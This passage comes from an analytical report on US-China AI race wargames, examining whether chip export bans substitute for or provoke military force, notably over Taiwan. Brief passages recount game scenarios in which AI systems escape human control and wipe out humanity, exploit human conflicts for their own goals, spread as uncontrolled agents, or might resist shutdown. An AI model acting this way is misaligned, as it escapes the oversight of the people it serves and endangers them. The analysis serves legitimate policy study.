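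The same paper describes Taiwan as a frequent topic but "not determinative". The journal version, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), repeats this, and both versions report that military power often plays no major role before the end of the game.

The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because "determinative" refers to the result of the race. If losing TSMC delays American companies without stopping them, they can still reach the top of the tree, and the outcome still depends on who deploys first and whether the system is safe. An invasion can therefore be a disaster for Taiwan without deciding the race. The statements also cover different sets of games, since the fraction comes only from the most recent ones. The facilitators noticed that players' knowledge of AI grew over the years, and players who understood how much depends on TSMC might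 well have targeted its plants more often.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report how often a chip ban came first, so the published fraction is compatible with two very different estimates of how risky a ban is. If the American team banned chip exports in nearly every recent game, then China left TSMC alone after most bans, and a ban looks fairly safe. If the team did so in only a third of them, and those were the games in which China invaded, a ban looks like a very strong provocation.

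The motive is also unclear. "Compute was the leading factor" could mean that China's players wanted chips Washington had refused to sell them. It could also mean that they wanted to deprive American companies of chips, or to have more of their own. Only the first motive would make the invasion a response to economic coercion, since the other two could exist without a ban.

The facilitators' records aren't enough to settle this. After each game, the facilitators were encouraged to fill in a form describing the main events and ranking the presence of eleven themes. The themes they mention include agreements, military actions or threats, espionage and competition for talent. They completed the form for only 17 of the 43 games and wrote reports for clients on about a quarter. For the rest they relied on memory, sometimes of games played almost four years earlier.

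A fourth researcher, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games, prepared a summary for each facilitator from that person's own forms. Each facilitator then listed answers to three agreed questions independently before they sorted the answers into groups together. This reduces the risk that one person's preferred account becomes everyone's. However, it can't recover an export ban that nobody recorded, and the facilitators had already been discussing their observations with each other throughout the four years.

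Someone could improve the record with little effort by noting every economic move, the target's next action and the reason the target's players gave before they heard the facilitator's ruling. Repeating the game with and without a ban would reveal more about the ban's effect, but this is hard to do when each session takes a dozen people and five hours. A two-player game is easier to repeat, which is one attraction of Breakwater, the game in the RAND Corporation's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026).

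### The Paris game

One documented Intelligence Rising session included a chip ban. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes the game, which Gruetzemacher moderated in Paris with 12 players, including former government officials, academics and AI researchers.

About an hour into the game, with the simulated date at 2026, the American team blocked all chip exports to China to hold back its AI development. The moderator told the players that the ban had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

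A player chose the ban, but the moderator linked it to an invasion, and TIME does not report the China players threatening one. There is also no figure for the odds of an invasion. The moderator's words would fit a rise from 2% to 4% or from 20% to 60%, which a president would treat very differently.

This is a slightly strange announcement in a game with a live opponent. If people are playing China, the odds of an invasion depend mainly on what they decide, so the moderator may have been forecasting their behaviour, in which case he could be wrong. Or he may have been making a ruling, for example that an invasion could now begin without the China team ordering it. That would change the simulated world whether or not it was realistic.

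Gruetzemacher had good reason to expect trouble over Taiwan, because he had facilitated 15 of the 43 earlier games and knew how often China's players had seized TSMC's plants. But past rulings had shaped those games too. If players learn from one session that capturing TSMC works, or that a ban makes war likely, their later moves become evidence for the next session's ruling. The moderator's comments could also influence the current game. TIME describes the moderator as reprimanding the players, and even a plain forecast that an invasion had become more likely could influence them by suggesting the idea to the China team.

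The link is plausible. While China can buy chips made in Taiwan, a war that stops production hurts both China and the United States. A total ban removes much of China's loss, so China has less to lose by wrecking or blockading the plants to slow the Americans. China's players might have reasoned this way, but they might equally have decided that an invasion would bring in the American military and do nothing for their laboratories in time.

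The account of the game includes no invasion. The teams kept racing, distrusted one another and put their resources into more capable AI and almost none into safety. In 2027 one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity with nanotechnology. So the one well-described chip ban in these games did not end the race or lead to a war in the time available. Nothing suggests that the American team had been considering force, so the ban can't count as a successful substitute for it. Because humanity was wiped out in 2027, the game also can't show what the China team would have done a few years later.

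### The AI Futures Project's exercises

The AI Futures Project, a research group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI that drew partly on wargames. The group also runs tabletop exercises in which people play the American and Chinese governments, leading laboratories, AI safety advocates and Europe. One player plays the AI systems, with goals that are drawn at random and may differ from what the AI's makers wanted.

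A participant who played two versions of the game has compared them publicly. In "Plan A", the American government is more competent than most people expect and far more worried about losing control of AI. It leads an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In "Optimal China", the Chinese government is the competent and worried one, but it also refuses to accept American dominance in AI, and the AI systems won easily.

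The participant attributed the difference to leverage. The United States had more compute and international influence. If negotiations failed in Plan A, it could expect to win the race while accepting some risk of an AI takeover, so China had reason to take almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. In Optimal China, the same American advantages made a pause harder to negotiate. Even if China led in safety and put everything into closing the compute gap, it would have nothing to offer an American government that didn't care about the risk. It couldn't even win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose Washington.

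Here the compute advantage served as a threat without a new ban. A government that is already ahead can signal that it will carry on if the talks fail. This is a more peaceful use of economic strength than most chip bans, but it depends on the leading government wanting a deal. The organisers wrote that wish into the American role in Plan A, but the players reached the agreement themselves, and the two games are evidence that a lead in compute can help secure one.

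China was also weak partly because the game starts about nine months before superintelligence, which is too little time for a new chip factory to help or for an equipment ban to matter much. Another person involved thought China could have played more boldly, especially by pressing for a deal early.

Restricting mineral exports would have been an obvious threat for the China team to make. Mineral licensing can do damage within weeks, so nine months would have been long enough. The participant doesn't mention such a threat in the comparison. It might not have achieved much, because an American president who believes that superintelligence is months away could accept harm to the car industry. Still, a China team with mineral controls would have had something to trade, so the real balance of chokepoints doesn't support the claim that it had nothing to offer.

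At one point in the Optimal China game, non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed data centres and much of the world's compute. The public account does not identify who ordered the strikes or why, so it is unclear whether they were related to trade. Destroying existing compute makes Taiwan's new production larger relative to the stock that remains. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and Taiwan produces 4 more each month, or 4% of the stock. If missiles destroy 75 units, the same monthly output equals 16% of what remains.

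After such strikes, an export ban takes effect sooner because the target has fewer existing chips to rely on. Control of Taiwan's chip factories also becomes more valuable to both sides. Force can therefore both strengthen economic weapons and create a new reason to use force. In most theory about chip bans, the economic move leads to the military one, but this game shows that players may act in a different order.

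The AI player adds a complication that Intelligence Rising handles through its safety rules. According to the same participant, the AIs used any conflict between humans to advance their own goals. By the later stages, every important human player needed AI advisers. The AIs may therefore gain from prolonging a trade war, and a Chinese official deciding how to respond to a ban might be taking advice from them.

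Players have also shared stories from the group's other exercises. In one game, the AIs all had goals their makers didn't intend, and they refused to make themselves rapidly smarter because they doubted they could control their successors. These stories reveal a lot about how people imagine AI, but they contain nothing about sanctions or minerals. Players tend to retell the surprising parts of a game, which seldom include export rules.

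A related project replaces the human players with AI models. *AGI multi-agent alignment simulation* has four AI companies compete for compute, capital and influence in yearly steps, and lists the Intelligence Rising findings among the patterns to look for. The simulation includes supply-chain disruption as a built-in shock. If the companies then slow down or turn hostile, that could be informative about the effects of shortages, but it could not show that a government would choose to cause one.

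The exercises closest to real decisions remain secret. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that starting in 2022, American officials used the White House Situation Room to work through scenarios for the arrival of AGI, playing the two countries' likely moves against each other. The Commerce Department, which administers most export controls, took part. Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended.

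### Who plays China, and under what assumptions

At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and in at least 25 games they were the majority. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that this expertise makes the moves more realistic. It probably does for laboratories' moves, but it is less help in judging how the Chinese leadership would weigh an export ban against the risks of an invasion.

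Twenty-one of the games took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, a few elsewhere in Europe and one in Singapore. Eight were fully remote, and none took place in China. The players came mostly from the United States and Europe, and many were more comfortable in Western roles. The facilitators warn that players who feel confident in a role may still play it inaccurately, and found that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other.

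The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a game about Taiwan in which Americans playing China faced two versions of the US National Security Council, one made up of people and the other run by AI. The China team backed down against the humans, but when it faced the AI it decided to attack Kinmen and Matsu, islands that Taiwan holds near the Chinese coast, in preparation for a full invasion.

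The National Security Institute's analysis suggests that the humans had signalled more willingness to act aggressively, while the AI had signalled that it would try to minimise confrontation. If that is right, an American team that answers every crisis with trade measures might look reluctant to fight, and so invite the attack it hopes to avoid. But the institute also raises the possibility of mirror imaging, in which people assume that a foreign government thinks as they do. The China team may have shown how Americans respond to other Americans who seem timid. The same objection applies to a Western player who invades Taiwan over chips in Intelligence Rising.

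According to another essay in War on the Rocks, games give players a strong bias toward action, and small numbers of runs with uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming. Intelligence Rising gives each team two policy actions every turn. Players are unlikely to use both to wait, although absorbing the loss is one of the most common things a real target can do. This would exaggerate how often targets respond to a ban at all and, if a team had already tried milder responses, how often they use force.

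TIME points out that the rules also assume very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and is highly likely to be dangerous. The designers originally made AI progress in the game faster than their own median forecasts, to give players a feeling for rapid change, and were surprised when real progress kept up. Players who think AGI could kill everyone have a reason to cooperate, but they also have a reason to bomb a rival that looks careless.

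The belief that coming second is a catastrophe matters more for chip bans. Players in these games generally treated a rival's success as a threat to their country's values or survival, and the facilitators describe the game as implicitly zero-sum. A target with that belief may attack over a ban it would otherwise tolerate, as the payoff examples in the previous section showed.

The designers concede most of this. They write that their roles may push the story in particular directions, both openly and unintentionally, and they would like other teams to build and run their own games. They describe Intelligence Rising as primarily a teaching exercise, and Gruetzemacher told TIME that he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense" of how fast things can go wrong. A facilitator with that aim has good reason to warn players that a chip ban could bring on an invasion, even if the odds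 behind the warning are a guess.

Organisers could test how much the fear of coming second influences players by changing one rule, so that the runner-up receives the technology a year later on guaranteed terms. If China's players still seized TSMC's plants after a ban, the ban itself would look much more dangerous.

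## Exercises in which US officials choose a response

In race games with live teams, the people who play China have usually never worked for its government. In other exercises, every player is on the American side, so the organisers can recruit people who have held the jobs they are playing, or similar ones. The RAND Corporation has published reports on a long series of these exercises, and the Biden White House held its own in secret.

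### A two-hour meeting of the president's advisers

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format of RAND's Day After AGI exercises. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Players represent their department's interests but don't have to imitate whoever holds the post. The session lasts two hours and requires no preparation.

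An expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players ask questions, discuss options their fictional staffs have drawn up, and recommend what the president should do. A second briefing describes how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and the players discuss it again. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first response.

The organisers wrote the staff options, and RAND changed them slightly between runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, so different groups didn't choose from exactly the same list.

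The game matches the real world except where the scenario changes it. Players therefore start with the export controls in force on the day of the exercise and decide whether to tighten or relax them. A group that met before Washington agreed to the sale of H200 chips to China started from a stricter policy than one that met afterwards.

The format predates concern about AGI. In 1995, RAND adapted its "The Day After" exercises, which it had used to study nuclear proliferation, to information warfare. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six runs that year of a scenario in which the United States and its allies are in conflict with Iran. The organisers revised the scenario as they went.

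Girven, who works on the series at RAND, said that by October 2025 the team had run nine AGI scenarios a total of 52 times, for more than 1,400 player hours. That works out at 13 or 14 people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

Many of these runs have little to do with economic coercion. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games about economic disruption, but the cause is AGI displacing workers, not a foreign government's sanctions.

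RAND's method of recording the exercises also makes chip bans hard to find. A notetaker follows the discussion, and analysts later search the notes for the issues that determined decisions, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the plans they wanted ready in advance. Because the United States already has export controls and an agency to run them, every player could support a tighter chip ban without asking for a new capability, and the ban might then barely appear in the findings.

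### Two Moonshots

Two Moonshots is the scenario closest to a chip crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend US$200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it says amounts to AGI.

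The players knew that either claim might be false, and they discussed whether China's timetable was technically plausible and whether the American company had what it said it had. They wanted the government to be able to judge such claims quickly and to work out whether the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage.

Players also debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving the laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. These measures would all speed up American development. On slowing China, the summary of the findings refers only to actions "to counter China's AI progress". It does not name export controls, and the phrase could cover a cyberattack on a Chinese laboratory as well as a chip ban. The published findings therefore don't show whether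 advisers preferred economic measures to taking or disrupting China's model, or whether they overlooked or rejected them.

The findings are more informative about the beliefs behind these choices. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity tended to recommend countering China's progress or accelerating America's. Players who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. (The safety fear is a familiar one at RAND. The Washington Times (2025) reported testimony by RAND's Jim Mitre that an AGI might act against its makers' intentions and, in the extreme case, resist being turned off.)

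Predd and colleagues found that players' belief in a first-mover advantage, a lasting benefit from reaching AGI before anyone else, also influenced how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but could undermine crisis stability. A crisis is stable when neither side thinks it would gain by attacking first. Players who believed in the advantage argued for a more aggressive response that would require the government to bypass its usual procedures.

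An adviser's support for a measure can depend on how long they expect an American lead in AGI to last, even if their view of how likely or how terrible a war would be stays the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a measure raises the American chance of reaching AGI first by 10 percentage points and the chance of war with China by 2, and that a war would do 300 units of harm. The added risk of war then amounts to 6 units of expected harm. If being first brings a permanent advantage worth 100 units, the expected benefit is 10 units and the measure is worth the risk. If China would catch up within a year and being first is worth only 40 units, the expected benefit is 4 units and the measure is not worth the risk.

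Some of the options that threatened stability may not have been coercive. If the US government heavily funds a company that claims to have AGI, Chinese leaders may feel they are running out of time, even if no trade rule has changed. An adviser who rejects a chip ban as provocative but supports a crash AI programme at home may therefore not be choosing the safer option.

The 12-month deadline is too short for an equipment ban to work, and China could get through much of that time on the chips it already has. An adviser who takes the deadline literally therefore has a reason to recommend a chip ban at once, but also a reason to doubt that it will be enough. The published findings don't cover what such an adviser does next.

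These patterns also don't prove that the beliefs caused the recommendations. RAND didn't assign beliefs to players, and someone who already favours confronting China may readily believe in a first-mover advantage. There are no figures for how many players held each view. RAND could learn more by telling some groups in the opening briefing that a lead in AGI would last, and others that it would not.

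Still, in the real debate over chips, as in the players' arguments in Two Moonshots, the case for denying them to China depends on a forecast about AI. The think tank Brookings defended looser controls by arguing that superintelligence was not imminent, so strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market for little benefit. It claimed that AI progress had plateaued, which the advances of 2026 have made hard to defend.

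### When China might be the attacker

Girven lists Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency among RAND's other scenarios. In Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times from spring 2025, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible, but China is a suspect. A week later, in the second turn, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

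In every run, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

- If China was responsible, the attack was an act of war. The United States should respond assertively and try to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, Washington would want a broad coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, the two governments would have to cooperate quickly to lock down networks.

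Players thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise around Taiwan while asking Beijing for help. They also discussed steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening cyber defences and isolating data centres that might be infected.

Smith and colleagues list seven issues on which the players' decisions depended. None concerns sanctions or export controls, although the researchers had invited officials from the Treasury and the Commerce Department, the people most likely to suggest them. One issue mentions "socioeconomic measures", but it is about the side effects of emergency action on American society.

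The exercise is limited evidence that advisers skip economic measures once people have died, because the scenario had the US government considering military options against any state that seemed to be involved before the players spoke. A chip ban also does nothing to stop a cyberattack already under way. Players who feared more attacks in the coming days leaned toward aggressive and preventive action, and economic measures are usually too slow for that.

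A temporary ban could still have been better than a strike, because China wasn't behind the attack and Washington could have lifted the ban. But Washington needed Chinese help within a week, and the Chinese government might not have been eager to give it just after being wrongly cut off from chips.

The exercise also included fewer officials than its format suggests. Of the 50 players in the four runs, 17 were current or former US government officials, and 11 of those were in the same session. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, only one of the 12 players had a government background. Analysts may know more about AI than a cabinet secretary does, but they are less likely to have experience recommending an act of war to a president.

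### The White House scenarios

The participants in the process that Jake Sullivan began in 2022 were serving officials. TIME lists the Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, the White House science office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as taking part. The Treasury isn't on the list, though Sullivan may not have named everyone.

The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, an interview published in January 2026, describes the scenarios as ranging from trade wars to real wars, and possibly to the arrival of AGI. Officials could therefore have examined how one kind of war leads to the other.

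The interviewer asked whether private companies' interests won out over the government's in any scenario. Sullivan replied that officials "did not factor in the possibility" of the United States rolling back its own export controls. He called this perhaps "a failure of imagination" and explained that a reversal had seemed unlikely because the first Trump administration's policy was consistent with Biden's. In December 2025, Trump announced that the government would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

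Sullivan's admission is believable because he had little to gain by volunteering that the planning behind the controls had a gap. He had helped build the controls and spent most of the interview defending them.

The assumption could have distorted the results in either direction. If the controls are permanent, China's players have no prospect of regaining access to American chips. On Copeland's theory, force would then look more attractive to China than if the next president might relent. The assumption also makes American policy look more effective, because China never gets relief and companies never lobby successfully for sales. If officials treated the controls as fixed, they couldn't have tested what China might offer in return for lifting them.

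Sullivan has since written an article in *Foreign Affairs* with Tal Feldman, who worked on AI in the Biden administration. It sets out eight scenarios for competition with China. The scenarios are separate work and don't reveal what officials concluded in the Situation Room.

### China's missing answer

Nobody plays China in a Day After AGI exercise, and the organisers write the second turn in advance. Suppose one group playing Two Moonshots recommends a total ban on chip sales to China, and another recommends talks. Both groups then hear that an American company claims to have AGI. The first group sees no Chinese retaliation because the script contains none. The ban would look like a safe substitute for force even if the real Chinese government would have blockaded Taiwan the next day.

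This matters less for learning what advisers would recommend first, because real advisers also have to recommend something before they know how Beijing will respond. But they expect to have to deal with that response, and players who know that the session ends after two hours may be bolder. The format also can't show whether advisers would stick with a chip ban or turn to force once China had retaliated.

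The White House process came closer, because China's moves could at least depend on what the United States had done. But American officials still imagined those moves. If they expected Beijing to accept a chip ban without retaliating, nobody from outside the government was there to respond differently. RAND has tried another approach in its two-player game, Breakwater.

CNAS (2026) urged policymakers in August to run an exercise testing when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The same list of recommendations includes keeping American technology from helping China's AI development and preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China develops it first. An exercise with only American players might show when advisers would give up on export controls and turn to sabotage, but in a real crisis Beijing might act before that point.

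## Games of economic conflict between the United States and China

Players in RAND's exercises recommend a policy but don't see how a live China team would respond. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and CNAS have run games in which a China team does respond. These games concern Taiwan, chips and tariffs rather than AGI, but their published accounts describe moves and countermoves in more detail than those of the AI exercises.

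Some of what the players did should carry over to an AI crisis, such as which goods a target withholds, how allies react to a request for sanctions, and how easily one side mistakes a precaution for an attack. The time horizon doesn't carry over, because a China team that loses ground this year in a dispute about customs rules can try again next year, while a government that expects its rival to reach AGI within 12 months may not believe it will get another chance. Damage to the whole economy is also a poor measure of damage to AI development, since a country could lose a tenth of its output and still keep its best laboratory supplied with chips and power. These games are therefore a better guide to what a government would try first than to how soon it would give up on economic measures.

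### Three years of retaliation over Taiwan

In June 2023, MIT held a two-day exercise in which thirty experts played nearly a dozen countries, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *2023 US-China Economic Conflict Simulation*. The players included economists, former economic policymakers, business leaders and regional specialists, and US government representatives watched. The fullest account is *America Needs a Single Integrated Operational Plan for Economic Conflict With China*, by two of the organisers, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2023).

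The scenario begins in 2025. Taiwan has elected a president who advocates a "separate identity", and China has responded by holding military exercises near Taiwan's ports and imposing its own customs rules on the island's trade. The US president has told advisers to prepare economic responses and avoid military conflict. Because the scenario required economic measures instead of force, the American team's choice of sanctions is not evidence that officials would prefer them. The events that followed the sanctions are more informative. The game had three turns, each covering a year, and a control team decided the results.

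In 2025, the American team revised its tariffs to punish China's high-tech industries and expanded financial sanctions. The Chinese team retaliated by restricting exports of industrial inputs and some commodities to the United States and its allies. The restrictions covered chemicals needed to make medicines, and the American team had not expected to lose such basic materials. The Chinese team also sold US financial assets. America's allies refused to recognise the Chinese customs rules but at first didn't join the American sanctions.

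In 2026, the dispute spread to more industries. The US team froze some Chinese bank assets, put export controls on high-tech components and services, and organised its allies to halt direct investment in China. The China team increased government spending at home and worked with India, Russia and others to get around the sanctions.

China's players then tried to win over Europe by offering trade incentives while hinting that China might support Russia's war in Ukraine. The European players took the hint far more seriously than the offer and increased their support for Taiwan. Japan's players banned exports of high-tech equipment to China and used the coast guard to escort Japanese ships sailing to Taiwan.

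In 2027, the China team proposed a way out in which Taiwan would give Beijing detailed customs data and accept some symbolic loss of sovereignty. It also considered export restrictions severe enough to shut down a much larger share of China's own economy, which one participant called a "murder-suicide package". The United States and its allies backed military escorts for shipments to Taiwan if the Chinese sanctions and customs rules continued. When the game ended, it was unclear whether Taiwan would concede or the conflict would become more military.

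The escorts were the closest the US team came to using force, and the players chose them even though the president had told them to avoid military conflict. They may have thought escorts were consistent with that instruction because an escort is not an attack. But escorts would put warships in the path of whoever enforced the Chinese rules, and a collision could lead to fighting.

This is still weak evidence that a chip ban would lead to the deployment of warships. The escorts were a response to China's interference with shipping, which is already close to a blockade. Under a chip ban, the seller doesn't ship the chips, so there is no cargo to escort.

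After the first year, the China team ran short of ways to hurt the United States without doing at least as much damage to China. It considered ruinous trade restrictions rather than force, and made an offer, although the theory of preventive war suggests that a target that can't retaliate in kind has more reason to consider force. The team's response suggests that a government can run out of useful economic weapons and still keep bargaining, at least when it isn't running out of time.

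### What the conflict cost

According to MIT's economic modelling, the crisis had cost the world about $4.3 trillion in 2015 dollars by the end of the third year, or roughly 4% of the output forecast for 2027. China's GDP was 11% below its forecast, a loss of $2.2 trillion. The United States lost 4%, or $905 billion. Taiwan's economy shrank by 7%, 14% and 11% in successive years and ended 32% below its forecast. Together, Taiwan and all the other countries lost about $1.2 trillion. These estimates depend on assumptions about how quickly companies find new suppliers.

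The gap between Chinese and American losses widened considerably in the second year, when the American team found new sanctions and enlisted allies. China's economy would be at 89% of its forecast size and the American economy at 96%, leaving China's economy about 7% smaller relative to that of the United States than forecast.

Gilboy and Heginbotham regard this relative loss as perhaps the most important thing sanctions can achieve. They argue that sanctions can erode a rival's economic power and military potential even when they don't change its behaviour in the short term. This extends the argument for technology denial to a whole economy, and acting on it carries the same risk of provoking a preventive war.

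By the end of the game, the losses had also caused social and political instability in all the main countries. The China team began to worry about this halfway through, which could explain its offer in the final year. But leaders afraid of unrest might also find it harder to accept a compromise over Taiwan.

Gilboy and Heginbotham write that sanctions "are not a substitute for military action", though they can contribute to deterrence, especially against an attack that is mainly economic. This may well be true, but their exercise didn't test it, because the American players were never free to choose between sanctions and military action.

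### The chip game of 2021

CNAS designed its April 2021 chip game, which had American, Chinese and Taiwanese teams, to study how China could gain control over Taiwan's chip industry while staying below the threshold of war. The result therefore shows which means the players preferred within that limit, but not that China would prefer economic means to an invasion.

The China team used economic rewards at least as much as punishments, according to passages of the full report in Zafar's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition*. It offered conditional access to Chinese markets, banks and supply chains; money and education for talented foreigners; and subsidies for joint research. Its harsher measures included continuing to restrict Taiwan's agricultural exports and tourism. It also bought stakes in TSMC and in foreign companies such as ASML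 to get preferential access to chips.

The China team used military power only to support its other tools or to distract attention from its long-term strategy. Its military moves were minor and helped to conceal an economic campaign, whereas discussions of escalation usually treat economic moves as the milder first step. An American team that concentrated on Chinese ships might have missed a more important share purchase.

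The Taiwan team tried to make everyone depend on its chips. It deepened American reliance on TSMC in return for protection, and increased China's reliance partly to discourage Chinese companies from making their own chips and partly to gain leverage over Beijing. A total ban on sales to China would undermine this strategy, which requires China to have something to lose if TSMC stops production.

The American team's talks with Taiwan about sharing technology and building the most advanced factories outside Taiwan failed and strained relations between the two partners. Barnes (2022), in *How the computer chip shortage could incite a US conflict with China*, reports that the US players also wanted to bring Taiwanese chip engineers to safety in America, but the Taiwan team resisted because it feared a brain drain. Becca Wasser, who helped design and lead the game, said that whatever the United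 States tried by itself "really fell flat". CNAS (2022) describes the partners' conflicting interests as an opening for China.

Some experts doubt that chips would decide whether China uses force against Taiwan. Bonny Lin of CSIS told Barnes that they wouldn't be among the top three factors, because Beijing would give more weight to the political and military consequences of an invasion. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, compute was the leading factor in China's actions toward Taiwan in about a third of recent games. The comparison is a little unfair to Lin, who spoke in January 2022, before the broad American chip controls and the present race for AGI. But players in an AI game spend the whole session thinking about compute, while Chinese leaders would also have to consider the rest of their Taiwan policy.

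### Sanctions that are too weak or too risky

CNAS used another game in its research on how to sanction China. In the game, the United States, China and other international actors decided how to use sanctions in the run-up to a potential conflict over Taiwan. According to *No Winners in This Game* (CNAS, 2023), limited sanctions were less likely to change Chinese policy, but the United States and its partners might hesitate to impose severe ones because the effect on their own economies was uncertain and could be very damaging.

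The accompanying analysis sorts sanctions into three types, each with its own problem:

- Technology denial takes a long time to work, so it may be of less use just before a war. China's main military shipbuilders also get nearly everything they need at home.
- Embargoes on commodities leak. Energy, for instance, is available from many countries that probably wouldn't side with the United States.
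- Financial pressure gives the United States a clear advantage, because China relies on the dollar for international trade. But sanctions on China's central bank and largest commercial banks would cause enormous disruption, and no one knows how much.

CNAS expects that governments would probably hold back their harshest economic measures until a conflict was already under way. Only the milder measures may therefore come before military force, with the severe ones becoming part of the war. In that case, the severe measures would not fit well as either a substitute for force or a step towards it, because someone would already have used force.

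Waiting could also mislead Beijing. Governments usually resolve to impose sanctions only when a crisis arrives, and the effects take months or years to appear. If Chinese leaders see no agreement on sanctions beforehand, they may conclude that there will not be one. They could then start a war they would have avoided if they had known how other governments would respond.

A ban on exporting AI chips would probably be easier for an American president to order than most of the measures that made players in the sanctions game hesitate. Severe bank sanctions would threaten the whole American economy, whereas a chip ban would mainly cost a few American companies their Chinese sales. However, CNAS warns that targeting semiconductors more broadly could disrupt critical US supply chains.

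In *The Poison Frog Strategy*, a military wargame by CNAS, China has taken Taiwanese islands and the US team must try to get it to leave. Economic sanctions and information campaigns took too long and seemed too weak to compel a withdrawal, while stronger military responses risked a war that neither the American nor the Taiwanese team wanted. The China team avoided escalating further because it already held the islands.

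If an American team in that position relies on sanctions and neither side fights, the sanctions meet the definition of a substitute for force, even though China keeps the islands. Organisers who record only whether war broke out would count this as a success for economic coercion, but the players on the American team might not.

### Who retaliated in the trade game

CNAS held a day-long trade game on 17 March 2025, two weeks before President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country. *Want to Play a Game* (2025), a press account, reports two dozen players. *Game Over?*, by the organisers Kilcrease and Gertz, describes five teams, for the United States, China, Europe, North America (Canada and Mexico) and the rest of the world. The players included former senior trade officials from several countries and people who had served in the first Trump administration.

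The game had three turns, set in April 2025, October 2025 and October 2026. The organisers wrote the initial coercion, most of the US tariffs, into the scenario. The other teams chose how to respond and could use both economic and non-economic measures.

Most teams prepared to retaliate but initially held back to leave room for talks. The European and North American teams made deals with the United States, as did some countries in the rest-of-the-world team. Their offers included lower trade barriers, purchases of American goods, investment in the United States and joint measures against China.

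The other teams bargained mainly because they depended on the American market. More than 75% of Canadian and Mexican trade goes to the United States. Europe sends only 20% of its exports there, but European economies rely more on trade than the American economy does. The players judged that the US team had escalation dominance, meaning it could keep raising the pressure while suffering less harm than they would.

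Competition among the targets also helped the Americans. The targets might have done better as a bloc, but each could gain an advantage over the others by reaching a deal first, and no strong bloc formed. Kilcrease and Gertz compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. The players remained willing to bargain as long as they thought Washington was negotiating in good faith. When the US team refused Vietnam tariff relief, Vietnam turned to China.

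The United States and China eventually agreed to a limited deal with some tariff relief, which both teams regarded as short-term. The organisers, who played President Trump and could overrule the US team, had prompted the agreement by posting midway through the game that the president wanted a "big, beautiful deal" with China. The US team had to pause or withdraw its harshest measures against China, and the other teams stopped work on theirs until they knew what the president intended.

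Kilcrease and Gertz describe this deal but do not mention any retaliation by the China team. They note that the real Chinese government, unlike most others, quickly retaliated against the April 2025 tariffs. The game is therefore good evidence about dependent allies but poor evidence about China, which has more economic weapons than Canada and less reason to stay on good terms with Washington.

In the negotiations, players found it easier to agree on tariffs that punished a particular trade practice, because the target could change the practice. The US team was much less willing to lower tariffs meant to raise revenue or bring factories to America, since these had to stay in place to work. Both kinds did the same damage to the countries paying them. A chip ban imposed to keep China from reaching AGI is like a tariff imposed to move factories, because lifting it would defeat its purpose. China's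 negotiators could still offer something else in exchange, as teams in the trade game did, but Washington would have to value the offer more than delaying China's progress toward AGI.

The organisers also introduced security disputes to see whether they would wreck the trade talks. In the scenario, the United States held military exercises around Greenland without its allies and designated Canadian entities as terrorists over the fentanyl trade. The European and North American players stated their limits and worked together against the American actions, but they avoided inflaming either dispute. Some said a more open provocation would have made this restraint very hard.

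In another invented event, China seized a Taiwanese warship. Several teams offered to join sanctions against China, although the rules also allowed non-economic responses. This is one of the few cases in these games where players answered a military act with an economic one without being told to avoid conflict. However, they were playing officials from economic and foreign ministries, and they could trade cooperation against China for lower American tariffs.

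### When China withholds minerals first

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, held a workshop in July 2025 that opened with a Chinese export ban. *Critical minerals in crisis* (Blakemore, Harmon and Engelke, 2025) describes a scenario in which Beijing tells its exporters to stop supplying American companies with refined manganese and two rare earths, neodymium and dysprosium. The ban takes full effect a month later. No one played China, so the workshop offers evidence only about the American response.

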